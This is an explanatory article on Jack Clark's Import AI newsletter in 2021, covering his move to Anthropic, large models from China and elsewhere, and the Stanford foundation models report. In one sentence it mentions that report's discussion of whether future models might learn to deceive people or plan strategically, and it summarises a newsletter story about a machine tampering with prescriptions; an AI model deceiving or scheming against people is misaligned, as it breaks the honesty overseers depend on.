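# Import AI in 2021: Anthropic's founding, foundation models and Chinese large models

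## Jack Clark's move from OpenAI to Anthropic, December 2020 to May 2021

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, has written it since 2016 alongside his day jobs. The first was at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the GPT language models, where he rose to policy director. He left in December 2020 and over the following months helped found Anthropic, a competitor that calls itself an AI safety and research company. Import AI's readers learned of his departure within days and learned the new company's name at the end of May 2021.

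### The newsletter and its author

Clark came to AI through reporting. According to his own short biography, he was "the world's only distributed systems reporter" at The Register, a technology news site, and then the only neural network reporter at Bloomberg. In Heuristica's *Building Anthropic*, a transcript of a December 2024 conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, he recalls making graphs in 2014 of results on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and trying to get stories about them published. In 2015 he pitched Bloomberg a piece on the chip company Nvidia, because every AI paper had started to mention graphics processors. His editors thought both ideas were mad. The next year he asked Bloomberg to make him its full-time AI reporter and double his salary. He expected Bloomberg to refuse, and after sleeping on it, he resigned.

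Alistair Barr, one of those editors, recalls in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016* that he advised Clark against the move. OpenAI was less than a year old, and he thought it had no way to pay its bills except by asking Elon Musk for more money. Clark joined anyway and worked on strategy and communications before moving to policy. By June 2019 he was OpenAI's policy director and testified in that role before the US House science committee (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2019). He also sat on the steering committee of the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects data on AI progress.

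Barr says Clark's standing advice to anyone who wanted to learn about AI was to "just read the research papers", and the newsletter more or less follows that advice each week. An issue has about six items. Each has a headline, a one-line teaser, a short summary of a paper or a piece of news, and usually a paragraph beginning "Why this matters", where Clark gives an opinion. The first item in *Import AI 231* (Clark, 2021), from 11 January, is typical. Researchers at three American universities had built a system to check whether construction workers were wearing COVID masks. Clark says they adapted an existing object detector using about 1,850 images, tried it on four videos of road projects in Houston, and reported accuracy above 90% on average. In his opinion, surveillance is turning into a commodity that people can build at home. He adds that he had predicted faster growth of such tools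 in China than in America, and that this paper might be evidence against his prediction.

The same issue has a guest section on AI policy by Matthew van der Merwe. It closes, as issues normally do, with a very short science fiction story under the heading Tech Tales. In this one, a machine has meddled with prescriptions, and a court sentences it to twenty years on the cheapest, smallest computer that can run it. A list of "Things that inspired this story" follows.

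Import AI probably had somewhere in the low tens of thousands of readers in 2021, which is small for a news outlet but large for a digest of research papers. This is an estimate from other figures, because nobody seems to have published a subscriber count for that year. Big Kid Lab's *Newsletters* reproduces an undated blurb, from after the move, that puts the readership at "more than ten thousand experts". A 2022 biography, OECD's *Jack Clark*, gives a figure of more than 25,000 readers. By 2026 the figure in ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark* was over 100,000 a week.

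Import AI's readers included people with influence over the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, directed readers of its newsletter to Clark's item on MIRI's failed research projects. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, put Import AI on a list of projects that he believed had improved the odds of AI going well. Journalists read it too. A press excerpt among the comments on Clark's *About* page credits him with first flagging a paper and introduces him as OpenAI's policy director "speaking in a personal capacity". The excerpt is undated and may predate the move, so it is poor evidence that the press was slow to notice his change of job.

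### GPT-3, parameters and training compute

In much of his 2021 coverage, Clark assumes that readers know what GPT-3 is. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a neural network that predicts text, in May 2020. It estimates which word or piece of a word comes next in a passage, and writes by repeating that step. Earlier language models usually needed extra training for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could instead type a few worked examples followed by a new case, and the model would often continue the pattern correctly.

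The parameters of such a network are adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures how wrong the prediction was and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI described it. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) gives the amount of training text as 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 and 570 for GPT-3.

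Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the whole process takes. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which for GPT-3 gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the compute used to train GPT-3 as 3.14 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI also trained a small version, with 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens, using 2.25 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1,400 times fewer. For a fixed number of tokens, the compute needed grows in proportion to the size of the model. That is why so few organisations could train something like GPT-3 in 2021 that one newsletter writer could keep a list of them.

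### Leaving OpenAI

*Import AI 229* (Clark, 2020), published on 28 December 2020, did not mention a change of job. Clark was angriest in that issue about Google, whose lawyers and press staff had been editing the company's research papers to make them sound more positive, according to Reuters. He called Google's attitude "absurd, patronizing, and ultimately corrosive to civilisation-level scientific progress".

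OpenAI (2020) announced the departures the next day but named only one of those leaving, Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, who had helped to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. It said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman, the chief executive, looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come", and Amodei had told staff earlier that month that "we share the same goal" of safe artificial general intelligence. OpenAI also announced that Mira Murati would lead research, product and partnerships, and Altman said that the company's focus on safety research had never been stronger.

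Clark's name does not appear in the statement. In a later forum comment, Howie Lempel named some of the handful who left: Clark, Danny Hernandez and Amanda Askell from the policy team, and several others. Outsiders knew little at the time, and the person who linked the statement on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, asked whether anyone knew what the new project was.

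Clark gave his own account of the move in *Import AI 230* on 4 January 2021 (Clark, 2021). "I've moved on from OpenAI to work on something new with some colleagues," he wrote, adding that it would be a while before he had much to say about it. He said he would continue to research AI assessment and work on AI policy with various organisations. He also said the newsletter had always been a personal project and would continue. Issue 231, a week later, had no further news.

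The speculation continued until spring. On 20 May Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that OpenAI's top alignment researchers, including Clark by his count, had "left en masse for poorly-understood reasons". Scene Wiki's *Jack Clark* quotes part of the passage. Alexander said Dario Amodei was working with a new nonprofit called the Cooperative AI Foundation.

### Anthropic's launch

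Eight days later, on 28 May, the company publicly announced its existence and said it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a young company's first large round of venture funding (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other named investors were James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was one of Open Philanthropy's two funders, so an admirer of the newsletter and a backer of the new company belonged to the same small circle.

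Dario Amodei was chief executive and his sister Daniela was president. She had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business's *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. The announcement named no other founder. Daniela Amodei later said an original team of seven moved over together from OpenAI at the beginning of 2021, and Barr counts Clark as one of seven co-founders. AI Business's count of eleven consists of the Amodeis and at least nine other OpenAI employees who had joined by the launch.

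Anthropic said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. It planned to make large models more reliable, build tools to see what goes on inside them, and integrate human feedback more closely into how developers build and release them. Dario Amodei said the company expected to focus on research for now, though its stated goal already included making systems "more capable" and then deploying them.

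### The notice in issue 251

Clark told his readers about Anthropic on 31 May, in *Import AI 251*, three days after the company launched. They had known since issue 230 that he was working on something with former colleagues. But for almost five months and twenty issues, he had not told them that it was an AI company, or that it planned to research the same kind of large model the newsletter covered every few weeks. Readers could have made a fair guess by comparing his January notice with OpenAI's statement. It was still a real gap in disclosure, most likely because the company had not launched yet.

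The item is two short paragraphs under a headline that begins "What I've been up to recently". Clark says that he left OpenAI in December 2020 and has since been thinking about AI policy, measuring AI systems, and how to contribute to AI development "in an increasingly multi-polar world". As part of that, he has co-founded Anthropic with "a bunch of my most treasured colleagues and collaborators". He says the company is working on its research agenda and hopes to share more later in the year. He doesn't mention the $124 million, the investors or the Amodeis.

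Clark does not explain "multi-polar", but the next item in the issue makes the meaning clear enough. Under the teaser "The multi-polar generative model era arrives", he reports that the South Korean company Naver has built HyperCLOVA, a 204-billion-parameter model. Clark meant that companies in several countries could now build what only OpenAI had built a year earlier. The phrase is odd in a safety company's founding notice, because a new American laboratory full of people who had worked on GPT-3 adds another developer of such models, a point Clark does not address.

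The rest is mostly a job advertisement. Clark wanted to hire technical people, some to "measure and assess our AI systems" and others to work on policy and increase the information that governments have about AI. He invited anyone with a "particularly crazy high-impact idea" about AI policy to email him. The two jobs match the two things he had said in January that he would keep doing. Other items in the same issue, on a benchmarking tool and an OECD survey for classifying AI systems, cover similar subjects.

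Clark doesn't criticize OpenAI in the notice or say why he left. He had attacked Google in print in December, so his restraint here was a choice. But a recruiting notice would be an odd place to air grievances, and everyone involved had been publicly polite so far. His silence doesn't show whether there was a dispute or what it was about.

### What the founders have said since

Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes a press report that attributed the "schism" to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. The report cited two people familiar with the split.

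The founders gave their first long account in March 2022, in a friendly interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Daniela Amodei says the group wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small number of people who agreed closely on AI research and safety. Dario Amodei, her brother, describes the bet as "scaling plus safety". He expected larger models to be a big part of the path to general AI, so he thought the way to do safety research was to build and study them. The group had been pursuing this inside a bigger organisation and came to want one devoted entirely to it. Their account explains much that Clark's notice leaves out, including why people worried about AI would found another company to build it.

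Dario Amodei's account of why he left OpenAI has since become more critical. In a July 2023 interview, which Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) wrote up that September, he still talked about wanting to build a more trusted model. On the Big Technology podcast of 30 July 2025 (the date is from Fortune (2025)), he said that technical disagreement was not the reason. According to The Decoder, he had led the GPT-3 project but found that the people at the top made the decisions about governance, safety studies and release, and he had stopped believing that they were sincere. He said it would not work to serve someone "who's not an honest person". In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was no point arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", as reported by Business Today (2026).

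Daniela Amodei's account is closer to the one from 2022. "We were running towards something versus running away from something," she said in a talk that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published the same month.

It is hard to know how much weight to give the harsher version. By 2025 Dario Amodei was running a direct competitor to OpenAI, and in December 2020 he had thanked Altman in front of the staff and said they shared a goal. But departing employees do say gracious things, and the early press report of a quarrel over direction at least fits his later account. The siblings' accounts can also both be true, since someone can lose faith in an employer and also have a better plan.

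Clark has said the least of the three. The nearest thing to a dig at OpenAI is in his newsletter's blurb. In his 2019 testimony, he had called OpenAI "an artificial intelligence research and development company". In the post-move blurb that Big Kid Lab copied, Anthropic is "an AI safety and research company" and OpenAI is "an AI deployment company".

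## Large models from China and other countries, May to October 2021

Between May and October 2021, Import AI reported on several GPT-3-sized models from China, South Korea and Israel, including HyperCLOVA, the Korean model in the item after Clark's Anthropic notice. Clark repeatedly concluded that a model magnifies the culture in its training text, and that the ability to build such large models was spreading beyond a few American companies.

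He had already made the point about culture in March, when *Import AI 239* (Clark, 2021) covered M6, a model of text and images from Alibaba and Tsinghua University. He wrote that gigantic models would soon be "magnifying and minimizing different cultures" and wondered when India, Europe or Africa would produce one. The M6 paper reports training versions with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters but mostly gives results for the smaller one, an oddity that recurred all year.

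### PanGu and Huawei's chips

*Import AI 247*, from 3 May, opens with the headline "Finally, China trains its own GPT3". The model, PanGu, had about 200 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Its developers had collected 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text, roughly twice what OpenAI used for GPT-3. An earlier Chinese attempt, CPM, had only a few billion parameters and 100 gigabytes of text. Clark said PanGu did extraordinarily well on Chinese benchmarks for tasks such as text classification and common-sense reasoning. He wrote in his teaser that the world now had two public generative models "reflecting two different cultures".

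PanGu's developers trained it on Huawei's Ascend processors, using Huawei's MindSpore software. Clark labelled this "chiplomacy", his word for competition between states over access to computer chips. He didn't explain why, but a laboratory that can train a model this large on Huawei's processors is less vulnerable to American export controls. PanGu's use of Huawei technology was unusual. M6's developers had built on training code from the American chip company Nvidia, and Baidu trained its PLATO-XL model, which Clark covered in October, on 256 Nvidia cards.

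Europe also wanted its own supply of chips. In September, *Import AI 266* reported that the European Commission was drafting a law to increase funding for semiconductor design and production, after a year in which shortages had delayed products from servers to cars. Clark listed other recent moves in the international competition over chips. The US government had pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from exporting its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and had put tariffs on Chinese chips. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, had moved from Delaware to Switzerland. He told readers to watch Taiwan because the chipmaker TSMC is based there.

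PanGu had more parameters than GPT-3 but much less training. Clark noticed this and said that its developers had trained the 200-billion-parameter version "on way fewer tokens". The 1.1 terabytes is the size of the collection, and a model need not read all of it. The rule of six operations per parameter per token shows how much the difference matters. Clark gives no token count, but if the model read 40 billion tokens, for instance, training would have taken

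6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹⁰) = 4.8 × 10²² operations,

or about 15% of the 3.15 × 10²³ that the same rule gives for GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. To use as much compute as GPT-3, PanGu would have had to read about 260 billion tokens.

### HyperCLOVA and "model diffusion"

Four weeks later, in issue 251, Clark wrote that HyperCLOVA fitted a pattern of "generative model diffusion", meaning that multiple actors were now developing GPT-3-style models. His other examples were PanGu, smaller models from Sberbank in Russia and LightOn in France, and an attempt at an open-source GPT-3 by Eleuther, a loose collective of researchers. He argued that models "reflect and magnify the data they're trained on", so nations care how their culture appears in them. He pointed to the press release in which Naver, HyperCLOVA's developer, spoke of having secured "AI sovereignty" (in Google's translation).

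Clark gives little evidence for his claim about culture, which goes beyond the obvious point that a model trained on Korean text will write better Korean than one trained mostly on English. He doesn't compare what PanGu and GPT-3 write about any subject on which Chinese and American readers might disagree, and a keyword recognition benchmark can't settle the matter. Naver's press release is better evidence for the more modest claim that companies thought national ownership of a model would appeal to people.

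Naver announced that HyperCLOVA had 204 billion parameters, and Clark initially said he would wait for technical details to see whether it was truly comparable to GPT-3. By August he had dropped this caution, calling HyperCLOVA "a public Korean-language replication of GPT-3" in issue 262. The paper that Naver's researchers published later that year describes a model with 82 billion parameters. Naver may well have trained the larger model too, but as with M6, the announced parameter count and the published results were for different models.

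In June, *Import AI 253* reported that Eleuther researchers had released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that anyone could download. They trained it on 400 billion tokens, which took about 1.4 × 10²² operations, under 5% of GPT-3's compute. In Eleuther's tests, GPT-J was roughly on par with Curie, one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models. Clark called the release emblematic of "the multi-polar AI world we're heading into".

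He used the idea again in issue 260, when the German startup Aleph Alpha raised €23 million to build what it called Europe's largest "sovereign" language models. Unlike in his founding notice, he counted Anthropic among the new developers, along with Eleuther and the startup Cohere. He said it was an open question whether having more developers would make it harder or easier for them to coordinate.

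### Wu Dao 2.0 and the VentureBeat quotation

The year's highest parameter count, 1.75 trillion, belonged to Wu Dao 2.0, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute with funding from China's science ministry and Beijing's city government. That was ten times GPT-3's count and 150 billion more than that of Google's Switch Transformer, according to Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*. BAAI demonstrated the model writing poems and essays, describing pictures and generating images from text. Its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said the institute was building "a power plant for the future of AI". Du adds that BAAI's leaders rarely spoke for five minutes at the launch without mentioning OpenAI.

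*Large Language Models for Chinese* describes Wu Dao 1.0, which BAAI presented in March, as a family of four models, although the version number suggests a single model that had grown.

The claim that Clark called Wu Dao 2.0 an example of model diffusion seems to come from VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* from the week of the launch. Its writer, Kyle Wiggers, introduced Wu Dao 2.0 as "the latest example of what OpenAI policy director Jack Clark calls model diffusion". He then closely paraphrased the HyperCLOVA item, including Sberbank, LightOn and the argument about national culture.

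That item does not mention Wu Dao. Clark published it on Monday 31 May, either the day before BAAI's launch, which Du dates to Tuesday 1 June, or the same day, according to Feng in *US-China tech war*. The judgement about Wu Dao 2.0 is Wiggers's, though he was entitled to apply Clark's idea to a new case, and Clark might have agreed. Wiggers also got Clark's job wrong, although Clark's notice about leaving OpenAI appeared directly above the item Wiggers was paraphrasing.

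Clark did not cover the Wu Dao launch. *Import AI 252* (Clark, 2021), from 7 June, has items on recognising people by their walk, software agents that use Android phones, and a billion words of Danish, but nothing on Wu Dao. Neither the next four issues, up to *Import AI 256* (Clark, 2021) in early July, nor issues 260 to 270 mention it. Wu Dao is missing even from his counts of large models. In August Clark listed OpenAI, Huawei, Naver and Israel's AI21 Labs as the developers with models of GPT-3's size. In October he called a model from the Chinese server maker Inspur the second Chinese GPT-3, after PanGu.

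Clark had covered HyperCLOVA from a press release, so the lack of a paper can't fully explain the omission. More likely, he did not think of Wu Dao 2.0 as a GPT-3-style model. In *Import AI 270* (Clark, 2021), he called a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia the largest publicly disclosed "dense" language model, which is true only because "dense" excludes Wu Dao 2.0.

### Mixture of experts and the parameter count

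GPT-3 is dense, meaning every token passes through essentially all of its 175 billion parameters. BAAI built Wu Dao 2.0 as a mixture of experts, a design that dates from the 1990s. Modern versions replace some layers of the network with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating network that scores the experts for each token. The gating network sends the token only to the one or two experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs. It learns this routing during training, so nobody decides in advance which tokens each expert handles.

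Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters that every token uses and 100 experts with 10 billion parameters each. Its total is 1.01 trillion parameters, nearly six times GPT-3's. If each token goes to two experts, it passes through only 30 billion parameters. Training takes about 6 × 30 billion operations per token, roughly a sixth as many as for GPT-3.

The idle parameters let a model store more without increasing the computation for each token. Three weeks after the Wu Dao launch, *Import AI 254* (Clark, 2021) covered a 15-billion-parameter image-recognition model that Google had built on this design. Google reported that the model could match the company's largest dense model with as little as half the computation when in use. A mixture of experts can therefore be more efficient than a dense model, but its total parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute and an even poorer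 guide to the quality of its writing.

Calculating Wu Dao 2.0's training compute requires the number of parameters active for each token and the number of training tokens, but the launch coverage gives neither. VentureBeat reports 4.9 terabytes of text and images, and in the interview *Wudao 2.0* (2022) the project's leader, Tang Jie, cites more than 1.5 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text. As with PanGu, these figures describe the size of the collected data, not the number of tokens used in training.

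BAAI did release some of its tools, including FastMoE, open-source software for training mixtures of experts. It worked with the common PyTorch framework on ordinary graphics processors, whereas Google's system needed Google's own chips. Hecate He, writing for the news site Synced, reported that FastMoE ran 47 times faster than a traditional PyTorch implementation.

BAAI said that Wu Dao's sub-models had beaten OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN at matching English text to pictures, and that one of them, CogView, had beaten OpenAI's DALL-E at generating images. Du's account includes no benchmark score for the full 1.75-trillion-parameter model. BAAI planned to bring its programming interfaces together on a platform the following year, so at launch outsiders had little way to check what the full model could do.

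At the end of June, Clark covered a study of the parameter counts of AI models in *Import AI 255*, under the heading "Parameters rule everything around me". The study was by researchers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They found that language models had doubled in size about every year and a half until some time between 2016 and 2018, and every four to eight months after that. Clark thought such a coarse measure could help people see the industry as a whole.

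But the largest model in the researchers' data was a Facebook recommendation system with 12 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as Wu Dao 2.0. Clark suggested that such systems might need so many because they take in so many kinds of input. He also distinguished dense models from sparse ones, which include mixtures of experts. A sparse model may have far more parameters, he wrote, but "less of them are doing stuff". This is the right objection to calling Wu Dao 2.0 ten times the size of GPT-3. Clark made it within a month of the launch, though he didn't name the model.

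### Jurassic-1, PLATO-XL and Yuan 1.0

AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1 in August. Its largest version had 178 billion parameters, 3 billion more than GPT-3, and performed about as well in AI21's own tests. The company used fewer but wider layers, which it said made the model more efficient to run. It also said it trained the model on 800 graphics processors for many months, though Clark pointed out that this means little unless one knows which processors it used.

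Clark was more interested in access. OpenAI vetted the people who wanted to use GPT-3, while AI21 had an automated sign-up form and apparently no waiting list, though he thought AI21 had said little about safety. Easier access may have done more to spread these models than a second company having one with 178 billion parameters, because developers whom OpenAI turned away could now use AI21's model.

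PLATO-XL, covered in issue 269, was a much smaller model that Baidu designed to hold conversations in Chinese and English. Clark gives it 10 billion parameters, but the title of Baidu's announcement gives 11 billion. With the larger figure and the roughly 100 billion tokens Clark reports, training would have taken about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, around 2% of GPT-3's compute. He still thought it deserved attention, because training any model with billions of parameters took good data, patience and engineers who could run many machines together, and few organisations had all three. His talk of diffusion can make the spread sound wider than it was, since it involved perhaps a dozen developers in 2021.

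A week later, in issue 270, Clark covered Yuan 1.0, a 245-billion-parameter model that Inspur had trained on 2,128 graphics processors with 5 terabytes of mostly Chinese text. He drew his boldest conclusion from it, writing that Yuan and PanGu together showed that "Chinese companies are peers with leading Western AI labs". He hoped American policymakers would take note.

His claim was defensible in terms of compute. AIwire (2021) reports that training Yuan took 4,095 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 3.5 × 10²³, roughly an eighth more than GPT-3's training took.

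The evidence on quality was weaker. Inspur had asked people to tell Yuan's writing from human writing, and they were right 49.57% of the time, compared with 52% in OpenAI's test of GPT-3. Clark called this "a big deal". Guessing gives 50%, so people could barely spot GPT-3's text either, and a test that both models pass can't show which is better. GPT-3 was also nearly a year and a half old by then, so matching it showed that Inspur could repeat the leading laboratories' earlier work, not that it was their peer.

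In February 2023 Inspur conceded that Yuan 1.0 still trailed ChatGPT and was not ready for mass deployment, according to TechNode's *Inspur says Yuan 1.0 not ready for mass deployment* (2023). The comparison is a little unfair to Clark, since ChatGPT came out a year after Yuan, but it suggests that the American lead had not closed in 2021.

### How the reading has held up

*Trends in China's LLMs*, a study by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that BAAI later released BaGuaLu, a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters, and that the race for parameters eased after DeepMind published its Chinchilla model. Clark covered Chinchilla in *Import AI 290* in April 2022 (Clark, 2022).

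DeepMind had earlier trained its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher on 300 billion tokens. It used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. (The rule of six gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.) Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests than Gopher, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and the 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, which made it hard to treat parameter count as a measure of a model's ability.

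Clark mentioned Wu Dao in passing in issue 290, as a "trillion+ parameter" model, while discussing a position paper on large models from BAAI and many other institutions. Several of its authors worked at Western organisations such as Microsoft and New York University, but asterisks by their names marked the work as BAAI's. Clark read the paper as a "statement of intent" from a state-backed laboratory that had the engineers to act on it. He predicted that if BAAI built the models, they would spread "much more evenly throughout China's AI ecosystem" than a private company's would.

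Chinese models improved and spread, though private companies did much of the development. GovAI's study notes that Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a new record on SuperGLUE, an English-language benchmark, so some Chinese developers were already competitive on Western tests. In 2022, Clark ran the headline "The world's best language model is Made in China" in *Import AI 299*. In 2025, the headline of *Import AI 421* described Kimi 2 as "a great Chinese open weight model", meaning that anyone could download its parameters. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, is a private company, and its models are available well beyond China.

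## Stanford's foundation models report and the question of who can build them, August 2021

Nearly all the developers of GPT-3-style models in 2021 were companies. In August, a large group of researchers at Stanford University named such models "foundation models" and published a long report on what might happen if much of AI came to depend on them. Clark spoke at Stanford's workshop on the report. In Import AI, he covered the report briefly and used his opinion paragraph to discuss how few organisations could build the models.

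### The report and its two main ideas

Rishi Bommasani, a doctoral student, and 113 co-authors released *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, 2021) on 16 August. The paper was 212 pages long and had sections on subjects from robotics to law. It also introduced Stanford's new Center for Research on Foundation Models, whose director, the computer scientist Percy Liang, was its last author.

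Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues defined a foundation model as any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training is usually self-supervised, meaning that the right answers come from the data themselves, as when GPT-3 learns to predict the next word in existing text. To adapt the model, a developer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task, or can write a prompt. Their examples were GPT-3, OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP, and BERT, a language model that Google developed in 2018. They said that the underlying techniques had existed for decades and that the scale was new.

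The Stanford report's two main ideas were emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a model acquires abilities nobody designed. For example, GPT-3 could take on new tasks from a prompt, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The drawback is that nobody has a complete list of what such a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues admitted that researchers did not clearly understand when these models fail, and discussed whether later ones might learn to deceive people or plan strategically.

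Homogenization is the reuse of the same few models in many products. Fixing a fault in the shared model can improve every product that uses it, but those products also inherit any faults that remain. Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) reports that when researchers asked GPT-3 to complete a sentence containing the word "Muslims", it produced violent language more than 60% of the time. A homework helper and a customer-service tool that both ran on GPT-3 would start with this bias, even if their developers had not considered religion.

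Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed that these were the two most important themes, but he argued in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2021) that the Stanford group had not carried them to their logical conclusions.

### Clark on the industrialization of AI

Clark covered the report in *Import AI 263* (Clark, 2021) on 23 August, the first day of the workshop. He says in a summary of two short paragraphs that people use these models in many ways their developers did not anticipate. He calls the paper "worth skimming" for its account of the models' effects in different fields, but doesn't mention homogenization.

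Clark wrote that foundation models matter mostly "insofar as they're bound up with the broader industrialization of AI". He meant that a few organisations had built systems for putting large amounts of computing, data, training time and engineering work into a single model, and that these systems produced foundation models. He had also used the word "industrialization" in the previous issue, for a much more modest product. Researchers at two Texas universities had packaged seven existing methods for recognising actions in video, and Clark was pleased by the "plumbing", which let a programmer use them with a few lines of code.

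He put the idea most clearly the following year, in The Economist's *Huge "foundation models" are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022). AI models used to be "very speculative and artisanal", he said, but had become "predictable to develop". By that September he had used the phrase in written testimony to the US Senate, *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (Clark, 2022). In its subtitle, he promised to explain how America could take advantage of "the industrialization of AI".

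The Stanford definition describes what people can do with a model once it exists. Clark was more interested in what it takes to build one, and Tech Brew reported that GPT-3 cost $12 million to train. So he concluded that foundation models reveal "very significant power asymmetries in AI development", and that people should try to increase the number of actors who can work on them.

Clark doesn't specify in his item on the Stanford report whether he wanted more people to "work on" large models by adapting them, studying them or training their own, which is by far the most expensive of these. Another item in the same issue shows why the difference matters. A group of hobbyists called pone.dev had fine-tuned GPT-J, Eleuther's free model, on My Little Pony fan fiction, and Clark announced "the era of DIY AI". Hobbyists with some spare time could already adapt a model, but only because somebody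 else had trained and released it.

### The workshop talk

Clark's talk was titled "What Has Happened, Where Are We Going, and Who Gets to Build Them". Stanford CRFM's *Workshop Agenda* (2021) schedules it for 10 a.m. California time, right after Liang's introduction, and lists Clark first as a co-founder of Anthropic, then as co-chair of the AI Index and of an OECD group on classifying AI. The other three keynote speakers were Yejin Choi of the University of Washington, Slav Petrov of Google and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face.

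Clark told his newsletter's readers that he would discuss "the centralization of resources and power", and invited their comments. The workshop's organisers already saw this as a problem. Their list of questions included how to reason about the centralization of power that generally comes with foundation models, and how to distribute the benefits better. The panel was fairly representative of the field, since four of its five members, including Clark, worked for companies.

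### Objections to the name and to Stanford's part in it

Meredith Whittaker, faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told Tech Brew that Stanford had "renamed something that already had a name". Google had fired Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. Whittaker argued that anyone searching for "foundation model" would miss that history, and called the new name "an attempt at erasure".

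Bommasani and Liang replied to their critics on 18 October, in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). They said "large language model" was too narrow, because developers were training similar models on images, proteins and computer code, and that "pretrained model" wrongly suggested that the noteworthy work came after pretraining. They had considered other names, including "base model" and "pluripotent model", debated for several weeks, and held a tournament. They conceded that the name they chose might obscure earlier criticism but thought it made that criticism more serious, because a fault in a foundation matters more than a fault elsewhere. This is a reasonable defence of a broader term but a weaker answer to Whittaker. Her point was about what people would find when they looked these models up, and Bommasani and Liang acknowledged that the best-known ones were language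 models.

Other critics disputed that the models could be a foundation for AI. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told the workshop that they were "castles in the air". In *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021), he argued that intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that language models lacked this grounding. He did not object to training big general models and then fine-tuning them, which his own group had done for object detection in 2014.

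Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (Marcus and Davis, 2021) that programmers can build a word processor because the operating system underneath works almost perfectly, and that nothing about GPT-3 was that reliable. When they gave it a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. In their view, a real foundation would need, among other things, a running model of the world, common sense and the ability to reason about what it knows.

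Liang had already told Tech Brew in August that these were "shaky foundations". In their October reply, he and Bommasani went further, denying that foundation models were the foundation of AI and saying they had chosen "foundation" over "foundational" to avoid implying it. They agreed with Malik that grounding was important but pointed to models that had some, such as CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, and MERLOT, which learns from YouTube videos with their speech.

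The reply drops most of what Malik criticized, and he had already allowed that the claim might be stronger than the authors intended. Marcus and Davis's concerns about reliability were better founded than some of their predictions. They wrote that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database, but later models learned to do arithmetic and use databases.

Some critics also suspected Stanford of acting in its own interest. Marcus and Davis thought that when a university this influential backs one approach without seriously considering others, it sends a troubling signal to the whole field. They quoted the linguist Emily Bender's worry that exaggerated claims would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research, and another researcher's description of the name "foundation models" as a brilliant PR stunt. The Bulwark reported the following year that some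 people saw the term as one institution's bid for intellectual dominance, though it also detected professional envy.

Bommasani and Liang answered that many members of the centre were sceptical of foundation models and did research that was unrelated to them or even contradicted them. They believed that attention to these models need not displace other work. This doesn't quite meet the objection, because a centre full of sceptics can still gain money and prestige from a name it invented.

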